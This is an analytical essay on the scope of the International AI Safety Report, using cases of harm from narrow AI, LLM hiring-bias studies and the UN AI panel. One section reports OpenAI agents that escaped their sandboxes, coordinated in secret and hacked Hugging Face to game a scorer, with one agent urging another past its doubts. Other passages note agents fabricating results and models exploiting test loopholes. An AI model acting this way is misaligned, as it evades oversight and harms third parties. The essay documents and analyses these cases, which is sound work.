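Cost can understate Black patients' need for care, even though sicker people usually receive more of it. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, according to study extracts in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Autor, 2025). Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggested other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination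 and distrust of the health system.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, and the software predicts that the White patient will cost $7,000 and the Black patient $5,199. If the threshold for referral to a doctor is $6,000, the software refers only the White patient, even though both predictions could be exactly right.

The actual cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A developer who checked only these predictions would have seen little sign of bias. The bias appeared when the researchers compared patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers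 then worked. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure.

Researchers call this *label bias*. The label is the quantity a model learns to predict, and here it differed from the quantity that mattered. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later paper on the same problem, treats the health score as a well-known case.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

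The software's maker checked its own data on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted chronic illness as well as cost. The new version reduced the bias by 84% according to NIHCM, an American health research foundation, or by 86% according to Chicago Booth.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The maker's national check makes a local fluke unlikely, but it isn't direct evidence about competing products. The 46.5% comes from a simulation rather than a count of patients who missed out on care, and doctors could still recommend people who had not qualified automatically.

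Evidence this detailed is rare because companies seldom let outsiders see how such software works. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records, but they did not name the product. When Scientific American asked eight of the largest American health insurers about the findings for its article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, all eight declined to comment.

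The bias came from the choice of what to predict, not from the model being narrow. A large language model would probably produce much the same bias if a hospital asked it to find the patients with the highest expected costs. That system would count as general-purpose AI under the report's definition.

### Welfare: a learned model and a fixed rule

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a less clear case of harm from AI. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error and ordered them to repay their childcare benefits, often in full. Many fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

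From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

But officials used the model only to select whom to check. They decided themselves that parents had broken the rules, and a harsh reading of the law meant that small mistakes, such as a missing signature, led to demands to repay the whole benefit. Some of the worst-treated families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, and those investigations did not depend on the model. The scandal is therefore good evidence that a narrow model can direct official suspicion at a minority, but AI did not cause all of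 the harm.

Australia's Robodebt scheme often appears beside the Dutch case, but it is much weaker evidence about AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used automated calculations to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare. The central calculation spread a person's annual income evenly across the year.

Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half. The calculation would spread that income over all 26 fortnights and treat the person as having earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, when they had truthfully reported no income for those fortnights.

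Officials wrote that rule, and no model learned it from data, so even a report on every kind of AI could reasonably have left Robodebt out. The case shows what can happen when a government automates a bad calculation and leaves people to prove it wrong, but it isn't evidence about the faults that training can introduce, such as the label bias in the health score.

### Cars and weapons

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

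The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone. Investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. As in the Dutch case, a software fault caused harm because the people and rules around it also failed.

Crashes of ordinary cars with driver-assistance features are even harder to interpret. These features steer or brake while a person supervises, so investigators must work out whether the driver or the system was in control. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. The totals alone do not show which technology is safer. A fleet with 20 crashes in ten million kilometres has a better record than one with ten crashes in one million. Companies also differ in how quickly and completely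 they learn of crashes, so a car that automatically sends data to its maker can look worse than one that does not.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. There is much less public evidence about how often they fail, because armed forces rarely publish their tests or incident records. Bengio mentions them as a use of narrow AI, but their software need not be narrow. If a manufacturer fine-tuned a general-purpose model to recognise targets, the weapon would be a general-purpose AI system under the 2025 definition.

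### Narrow AI in the section on bias

The section on bias bears out Bengio's statement that evidence about narrow AI appears throughout the 2025 edition. It cites more than a hundred works, and the text explicitly describes five of them as studies of narrow AI:

- *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, on software that classifies faces by gender
- *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that predicts reoffending
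- a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of how accurate and fair such predictions are
- the study of the health score by Obermeyer and colleagues
- a study by Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio of male-dominated results from internet searches

Judging by their titles, five more studies appear to be about narrow systems, including software that recognises objects and software that labels text as positive or toxic. The count is approximate because the section does not always say which kind of AI a study tested. For example, it cites the work on labelling text in a passage about general-purpose AI.

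The section's table of sources of bias also uses examples that need not involve general-purpose AI, such as a hiring dataset that reflects past discrimination and a recommendation system that learns from engagement.

Studies of narrow AI also supply part of the theory. Bengio reports mathematical findings that an AI system may be unable to satisfy every definition of fairness at once, citing, among other works, Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 study of tools that predict reoffending. For example, suppose a tool sorts two groups of 100 people into high and low risk. In both groups, 60% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people go on to reoffend.

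| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the tool rates as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| People who do not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of those, people the tool had rated as high risk | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly rated as high risk | 33% | 11% |

A high-risk rating means the same thing in both groups, which is fair by one reasonable definition. But a person in group A who will not reoffend is three times as likely to get that rating as one in the other group, which is unfair by another definition. The definitions conflict because the groups reoffend at different rates, and this would be true whether the ratings came from a small statistical model or a chatbot. Bengio also cites researchers who argue that developers can often largely satisfy several definitions in practice.

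Bengio had good reason to use this evidence, because researchers have studied narrow systems for longer and several causes of bias, such as unrepresentative training data, affect both kinds of AI. But the 2025 edition could include evidence about narrow AI only where it helped to explain general-purpose AI. The health score fit in a section on bias, while there was no similar place for crash investigations, however much they might reveal about how people supervise automated systems.

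### Hiring on both sides of the limit

Early hiring software was clearly narrow AI. The best-known example is Amazon's model for ranking CVs, which became publicly known in 2018. It had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", according to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). The International AI Safety Report leaves out this kind of case because it falls under Bengio's list of harms from narrow AI.

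By the 2025 edition, researchers had also tested language models as CV screeners, and Bengio cited several of their studies in the section on bias. He reported that AI models used to screen CVs and write news often favoured White women's names over Black women's, though in some tests Black or Hispanic men did worst. He also cited research on age and disability bias in CV screening. The 2025 edition therefore covered discrimination by screeners that use language models, but not by narrow systems like Amazon's.

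The coverage changed again when the 2026 edition dropped the section on bias.

| Type of screener | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow model trained on past hires | Out of scope, though usable as evidence | Out of scope |
| Screener built on a language model | In scope and covered under bias | In scope, but with no section on bias |

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models with a method that economists developed to detect discrimination by human employers. They made up pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a first telephone interview.

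With 24,024 pairs per model, even small differences are detectable. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. That is a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points, in favour of White names.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, though two of those results lost significance after a correction for testing so many models, and the other four showed no significant difference. The researchers also compared men with women, and the table gives both results for five of the models. A positive number means the model favoured White or male applicants, and a negative number means it favoured Black or female ones.

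| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women. Gao and colleagues consider bias in either direction unfair, since applicants with identical qualifications should get the same answer.

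They suggest that the direction changed because developers changed how they refine models after initial training. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the evidence for a change between generations is limited because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023. Release dates also do not fully explain the results, since two models that Meta released in 2024 behaved differently. The smaller favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger showed no significant racial gap.

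GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger than the 1.6 points that economists found in a field experiment with 108 large American employers. The two are hard to compare, because a two-point gap matters more when 7% of applicants get a call than when 90% do. The models were also answering a one-word question about invented people, while a commercial screener might rank applicants, follow an employer's detailed instructions or hide applicants' names.

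The method would also have missed the fault in Amazon's model. The applicants in each pair had the same work history and education, so the experiment could detect a reaction to names but not an unfair penalty for something else on the CV. A language model could pass this test and still give lower scores to people who had taken time off to raise children.

Even so, the results are a reason to keep the evidence on hiring up to date. The 2025 edition's summary, in which White women's names often did better than Black women's, might mislead an employer choosing a model now. The studies behind that summary used different methods, so the newer results do not show that those studies were wrong.

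Limiting the report to frontier AI suits this problem poorly. Many of the models Gao and colleagues tested are small, cheap versions of a company's best system, and an employer with thousands of CVs to read has an obvious reason to choose a cheap one.

Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, must face a class action. The plaintiffs allege that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that these claims are true.

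## Is general-purpose AI less understood and more dangerous than narrow AI?

General-purpose AI is harder to test than narrow AI and could probably cause much worse harm. But much of the best-documented harm up to 2023 came from narrow systems, and counts of AI incidents are too unreliable to show whether that has changed. The International AI Safety Report gives three scientific reasons for its choice of subject, none of which depends on general-purpose AI having done more harm so far: general-purpose AI has advanced fastest, its risks are less studied and understood, and governments most need help where there is the least evidence.

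### The fastest progress

Speed matters to a safety review because it leaves people less time to notice a new risk and respond. Bengio's example is students cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited several years for research would have responded far too late.

There is good evidence that general-purpose AI has improved quickly. For example, the best score on SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix bugs in real software, was 2% in October 2023, 26% in May 2024 and 42% when Bengio finished the 2025 edition in December 2024. AI systems reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2024 and gold-medal standard in 2025. Progress has also surprised experts. When OpenAI announced o3, Bengio wrote that it had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he had thought was out of reach until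 recently.

Test scores are an imperfect measure of progress, and Bengio and colleagues warn that they often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

Whether general-purpose AI has advanced *fastest* also depends on how quickly narrow AI has improved. The introductions to the first two editions make the comparison without giving a figure for narrow AI. Such a figure would be hard to produce, because a chess engine's rating and a chatbot's exam results have no common scale. The claim is still plausible, because few narrow systems can have changed as much as general-purpose AI did between 2019 and 2026. In 2019, the best language model could not reliably write a coherent paragraph, and by 2026 leading systems could pass professional exams in law and medicine.

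But a technology that changes slowly can do as much harm as one that changes quickly. The software that ranks social media feeds reached a large part of the world's population before ChatGPT existed, and a welfare office can use the same flawed model for years. A slowly changing technology does need a new review less often, perhaps every five years instead of every year. That is a reason to give narrow AI less space in an annual report, but a weaker reason to leave it out of every edition.

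### Less understood and less studied

Bengio describes the risks of general-purpose AI as "less studied and understood". These are two separate claims, because a system can be poorly understood despite thousands of papers about it, or easy to understand even though no outsider has examined it.

Some of the evidence that general-purpose AI is less understood comes from how it is trained, because nobody decides what each of a model's billions of parameters should do. Developers therefore struggle to explain why a model gave one answer and not another, or to predict how it will respond to small changes. For instance, Bengio cites research in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten examples of harmful text could undo its safeguards.

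Bengio contrasts general-purpose models with complex software such as web search engines, whose developers can explain what individual components do and investigate why a particular result appeared. This is mainly a contrast between trained models and handwritten software. Narrow models vary much more than general-purpose models, which are nearly always large and opaque. Some narrow models are short, readable formulas, but others are large neural networks whose developers may be just as unable to explain an error, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle.

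A problem more specific to general-purpose AI is that it can do so many things that it is hard to test. A bank testing a loan-scoring model knows what information the model will receive and what kind of answer it should produce. A chatbot might give medical advice and also look for flaws in computer code. Testing 100 kinds of request in 50 languages would mean checking 5,000 combinations, even with only one wording for each. There are thousands of languages, and safety training sometimes fails in those that were rare in the training data.

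Testing also becomes less reliable as models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. A model that only scores loan applications may also fail unexpectedly, but it has no comparable ability to recognize a test.

The claim that general-purpose AI is less *studied* is weaker. Researchers have worked on narrow systems for longer, which is why the 2025 edition took so much of its evidence on bias from that work. But that research covers a small sample of the narrow systems in use. In terms of access, a popular chatbot is much easier for outsiders to study than a scoring system that a company keeps to itself. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital's internal records to find the bias in one health score, while Gao and colleagues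 could send invented job applications to language models.

The risks of general-purpose AI are sometimes better studied than those of narrow AI. For example, researchers have done more work on the biological risks of chatbots than on those of specialised biological models, some of which are narrow.

Research on the two kinds of AI also overlaps. In "AI Safety for Everyone" (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed mostly peer-reviewed AI safety research and found a large amount of work on practical problems with existing systems. One such problem is *adversarial robustness*, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. Much of the early work on this used image classifiers, which are narrow, and researchers now study similar attacks on language models. The review mapped the topics safety researchers work on, so it does not establish which kind of AI they have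 neglected. It does suggest that a report on AI safety could draw on research well beyond the frontier. Kasirzadeh later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition.

### What the evidence dilemma can justify

Bengio and colleagues say the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting while harm may grow, is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest.

A simplified example shows why a review might be most useful there. Suppose a safeguard costs £5 million and would certainly prevent an attack that would cost £100 million. The expected cost of doing nothing is the chance of an attack multiplied by £100 million, so the safeguard is worth buying if that chance is above 5%. If experts' estimates range from 1% to 20%, officials cannot tell whether to buy it. A review that narrowed the range to between 8% and 12% would show that it is worth buying. But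 if everyone already agreed that the chance was about 60%, a more precise estimate would not change the decision.

By this reasoning, governments may not need another scientific review of harms such as the Dutch benefits scandal. They already have strong evidence that a risk model can direct suspicion at a minority, so they probably need better rules or the will to enforce them.

However, a review can narrow the range in this example only if relevant research exists. Where there are almost no studies, the estimates may still run from 1% to 20% after a hundred experts have written one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for some of the risks they cover, particularly those that may arise from future capabilities, depends on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. A review can still tell researchers what to study next, but it might help more on a subject with many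 scattered and conflicting studies.

Narrow AI also poses this dilemma, since an official must decide whether to buy a new fraud detector before knowing how it will perform. But waiting is riskier with general-purpose AI, because the official can usually switch the detector off, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Still, a system that can be switched off may be left running, as the Dutch tax authority's model was for years.

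Bengio suggests that the early warning systems companies and governments are developing could reduce the dilemma. Some of them require specific safeguards once new evidence of a risk appears. A government could then prepare without imposing every safeguard immediately, as long as people recognise the warning when it comes.

### The case that narrow AI has done more harm

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They objected that the summit concentrated on remote risks from frontier AI while algorithms were already putting people out of work and affecting their access to loans. They also complained that the government had largely shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI.

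The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, likewise wanted AI safety to include the harms that existing systems cause. It has since commented on drafts of all three editions of the International AI Safety Report.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more technical criticism in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. They are especially critical of *predictive AI*, their term for software that predicts a person's future so that an institution can make a decision about them. They argue that such predictions are often much less accurate than vendors claim, because people's lives depend on chance events and on circumstances that no dataset records. More data and better models can solve only part of that problem.

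Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. In one well-known case, researchers trained a model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk.

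Predictive AI and narrow AI overlap but are different categories. A chess engine is narrow AI but doesn't predict people's futures, and a language model that screens job applicants is general-purpose AI used for prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism therefore supports covering a particular use of AI more directly than covering all narrow AI.

Narayanan was also a senior adviser for all three editions of the report, and Kapoor joined the writing group for the 2025 and 2026 editions. The writers therefore had access to their criticism, but the two men's participation does not mean that either agreed with the scope.

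The critics' claim about past harm was strong when the open letter appeared, because ChatGPT was less than a year old, while institutions had used narrow systems to make decisions about people for decades. The comparison is less clear now. In January 2025, Bengio listed several well-established harms from general-purpose AI, including scams, sexual images of people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A year later, Bengio and colleagues put the number of users at almost a billion.

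The critics and Bengio could both be right, since the critics' claims are about past harms and his are about future ones. Their deeper disagreement is about priorities. People who give most weight to known victims will want a report that covers welfare and hiring software, even if the worst possible failure of that software is limited, while those who give most weight to severe but uncertain harm will prefer a report on frontier AI. More evidence could narrow this disagreement, but part of it is about values.

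### Why counting incidents does not settle it

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which Bengio mentions, and the independent AI Incident Database both collect reports of harm from AI. Both depend heavily on news coverage, so a comparison of their totals for narrow and general-purpose AI would partly reflect what journalists find interesting.

This probably makes narrow AI look safer than it is. Someone who gets a bizarre answer from a chatbot can post a screenshot within minutes, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision, let alone what kind of software it was. The patients whom the biased health score passed over also had no obvious reason to suspect an algorithm.

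Some harm from general-purpose AI is just as hard to see. A scammer has no reason to reveal that a chatbot wrote the message, and a company may not know that its AI agents have attacked someone.

Counting database entries would also treat large and small incidents as equal. A fake photograph that fooled a few people and a benefits scandal that affected tens of thousands of families could each be one entry. Even a count of victims would need to account for how many people use each kind of AI and for how long.

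METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The list is useful evidence that such behaviour recurs, but it includes only agents, so it cannot show whether they are more or less harmful than narrow systems.

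### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The most serious of these incidents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have, but it had not asked them to attack another company.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work in *sandboxes*, which are isolated virtual computers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Its agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal software service and then used that service to reach the internet.

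| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team begins repairs that also erase the message board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back online |
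| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face login details and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its own agents were responsible |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They had also broken into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company.

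The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had done it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

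Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One paused for this reason, but another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a deadline of six minutes.

A narrow program for finding software flaws might have found some of the same weaknesses. But the agents also read a research paper about the test, searched for login details, divided up the work and coordinated it in writing. With a narrow tool, people would have had to do most of this. The incident is good evidence that generality can make an AI system more dangerous by letting it combine skills that would otherwise require a team.

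The Hugging Face breach also supports the claim that people understand these systems poorly. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened. On 17 July, the company even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the discovery on 20 July.

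The later explanations differ in emphasis. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The accounts are compatible, since some agents may have been looking for solutions and others for information about the scorer. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, more than most outside investigators will have.

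This case may not generalise, because the agents had unusually large amounts of computation to spend on each task and the test rewarded hacking. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI limited it to the week from 7 to 13 July.

The damage was also small compared with the harm from the Dutch benefits scandal. Forlini points out that a similar attack on a bank or hospital could have had more serious consequences. That is a reason to worry about what general-purpose AI might do, but it does not add to the harm already done.

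The 2026 edition uses "loss of control" to mean that AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The incident also fell short of a full loss of control in this sense, because OpenAI stopped the test and quarantined the research model. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks. The attack does not disprove that statement but makes it less reassuring, because hundreds of agents acted against their developer's intentions for days before anyone at the company realised what they were doing.

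### Was the choice right in 2024?

The interim report of May 2024 listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the risks that could emerge as general-purpose AI improved, and noted that researchers disagreed about how likely these were. The events of July 2026 suggest that it was right to take these risks seriously.

In his closing note to the interim report, Bengio wrote that he was "confident that this was the right decision" to cover only general-purpose AI. He also admitted that the variety of AI models makes any group of them hard to define cleanly, and that, for lack of time, the report left out many important issues or covered them only briefly.

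The interim report has a page of "Differing views" for panel members who still disagreed with the near-final text. It contains two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In the first, he objects that the tone is excessively negative. In the second, he asks for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on areas such as education and democracy, and calls the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. Such assessments are relevant to welfare and hiring software, so the second entry comes closest to the critics' concerns, but Seoighe did not ask for the report to cover narrow AI.

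No one recorded an objection to the general-purpose limit, but this is only weak evidence that everyone agreed with it. The panel had helped to shape the scope at the start, and members could raise concerns during drafting without asking for a published note. The open letter's signatories had no equivalent right to record dissent, and Bengio acknowledged that only a "very limited set" of civil society organisations had contributed to the interim report.

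The July attack strengthens the case for covering AI agents, but it has little bearing on whether the report should also cover welfare algorithms, since a team with unlimited time could cover both. The case for excluding narrow AI therefore depends less on how dangerous frontier AI is than on how much work the writers can take on and whether other bodies assess what they leave out.

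## Who assesses the AI that the report leaves out?

No international body regularly reviews the scientific evidence on narrow AI as a whole. The UN's scientific panel on AI covers many of the harms that the International AI Safety Report dropped in 2026, but it too deals mainly with general-purpose AI. Laws, regulators and treaty talks cover AI in social media feeds, hiring software, cars and weapons. Some of them produce useful evidence, but they don't replace a scientific review.

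### What would count as a replacement

In the 2025 edition, Bengio left narrow AI to "other fora", and people do discuss every major kind of narrow AI somewhere. Whether those discussions make up for its absence from the report depends on what they produce.

The International AI Safety Report is a synthesis, in which experts weigh all the research on a question together. A synthesis on social media feeds, for example, would compare the Facebook experiments with the one on X and explain how far they conflict. Other processes give officials something different:

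- A law tells companies what they must do. Legislators can pass one without settling what the evidence shows.
- A negotiation establishes what governments will agree to. A government can block a text for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence.
- A regulator's file describes one company or product, often in confidence.

These can still help a synthesis, because a platform's file might contain the data that outside researchers lack. But somebody has to compare that data with the other evidence.

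Bengio and colleagues are more specific in the 2026 edition, where they aim to complement assessments of broader concerns and name the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel is the right sort of body because its job is to write syntheses. But the broader concerns they list (human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy) are kinds of harm rather than kinds of AI, so a panel could study every one of them in chatbots without ever looking at a narrow system.

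### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly set up the panel on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. It provides for 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must write one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. They may inform policy but not prescribe it.

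The resolution refers simply to "artificial intelligence", so the panel can study a feed ranker or a welfare model. Military AI is the only kind it cannot study, because the resolution limits its work to the non-military domain.

No more than two of the panel's 40 members can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, recommended the 40, according to the Inquirer. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel. Two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

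The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote, but appointing the members was more contentious. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that the Assembly approved them overwhelmingly despite strong American objections. According to the Inquirer, the Trump administration said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

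That matters because an assessment like this needs governments' trust. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments that take account of political realities. He writes that institutions that lose this balance lose their authority.

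The panel's future is also uncertain. Its staff support has to come from existing UN resources, though donors can add voluntary contributions. The General Assembly may decide, during a review in the session that begins in September 2027, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, a month after the 2026 edition came out, so Bengio and colleagues were complementing a body that had not yet started work. The panel released its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. As of early October, this appears to be its only assessment.

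The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* describes the next report as fuller and comprehensive.

### What the panel has written about narrow AI

The United Nations panel defines general-purpose AI in almost the same words as the International AI Safety Report, and calls it "the main topic" of its own report. It then adds a few sentences on narrow, or task-specific, AI.

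The two assessments complement each other fairly well on the subjects that the 2026 edition dropped. The UN panel covers bias, privacy, environmental effects, market concentration and the global divide in AI development, though it barely mentions copyright. The panel has therefore widened the range of harms under review, but not the range of AI systems.

**Recommender systems** get a few sentences from the United Nations panel, which states that algorithms optimised for engagement amplify polarising and emotionally charged content. In a passage on elections, the panel describes a platform that reportedly showed test accounts several times more content supporting one presidential candidate than supporting a rival. The platform disputed this.

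Good evidence supports the statement about amplification, including the Twitter experiment on divisive posts. But a policymaker would also want to know whether amplification changes what people believe, and the panel does not discuss the experiments in which changing people's feeds left their attitudes much the same.

**Decision systems** get about as little coverage. The panel notes that biased AI can lead to discrimination, and that many systems used to make decisions about people are too opaque for courts to establish who is responsible. It cites a study of companies that sell hiring software, but the report has no passage on CV screening, credit scoring or welfare fraud. The report doesn't mention cars either, and uses the term "self-driving" only for chemistry laboratories.

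The United Nations panel describes narrow AI in mostly positive terms, crediting task-specific systems with measurable gains in health, education and farming. In India, for instance, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The panel also considers task-specific AI easier to govern in high-stakes settings, partly because diagnostic tools fit within existing medical rules.

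That point is reasonable for diagnosis, where regulators already check new devices. It is less reassuring for a welfare office, which may be able to start using a fraud model without any regulator's approval. Systems that are easier to govern can also still be governed badly, as the Dutch benefits scandal illustrates.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a different criticism, that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. He approves of one line that traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, but thinks the rest of the panel's text undermines it.

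His objection seems especially relevant to narrow AI. With the biased health score, for example, the harm came from somebody's choice of what to predict.

The thin coverage may partly reflect how the panel works. Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule suits settled questions, but in unsettled areas such as research on feeds, it could leave out the disagreements that policymakers most need explained. The panel also had only four months between its first meeting and publication.

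The United Nations panel may go further in its later work. It lists possible briefs on child safety, legal and judicial systems, and financial markets. These could reasonably include teenagers' feeds, predictions of reoffending and automated trading. The list doesn't mention recommender systems in general, hiring or welfare, but the panel doesn't present it as complete.

### What European law produces

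The EU's Digital Services Act produces evidence about feeds more regularly than any UN process. At least once a year, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks that their services pose to elections, fundamental rights, children and public health, among other things. They must consider how their recommender systems affect those risks. Independent auditors then check whether the companies have met their duties, and the companies publish the results.

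A platform that assesses its own feed can use evidence that outsiders cannot see, such as unpublished experiments, but it has an interest in finding that the feed is safe. Companies can also remove confidential information before publishing their assessments, and they choose many of their own methods. If one company counts complaints from teenagers while another surveys parents, a reader cannot tell which feed is worse.

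Two other parts of the Act could help more. One lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study these risks. That could make researchers less dependent on voluntary cooperation like Meta's in 2020, though a company can still contest a request.

The Act also requires the EU's board of national regulators, working with the European Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks. This report is the closest thing to a regular synthesis on recommender systems, but it covers only the EU and relies heavily on information from the platforms.

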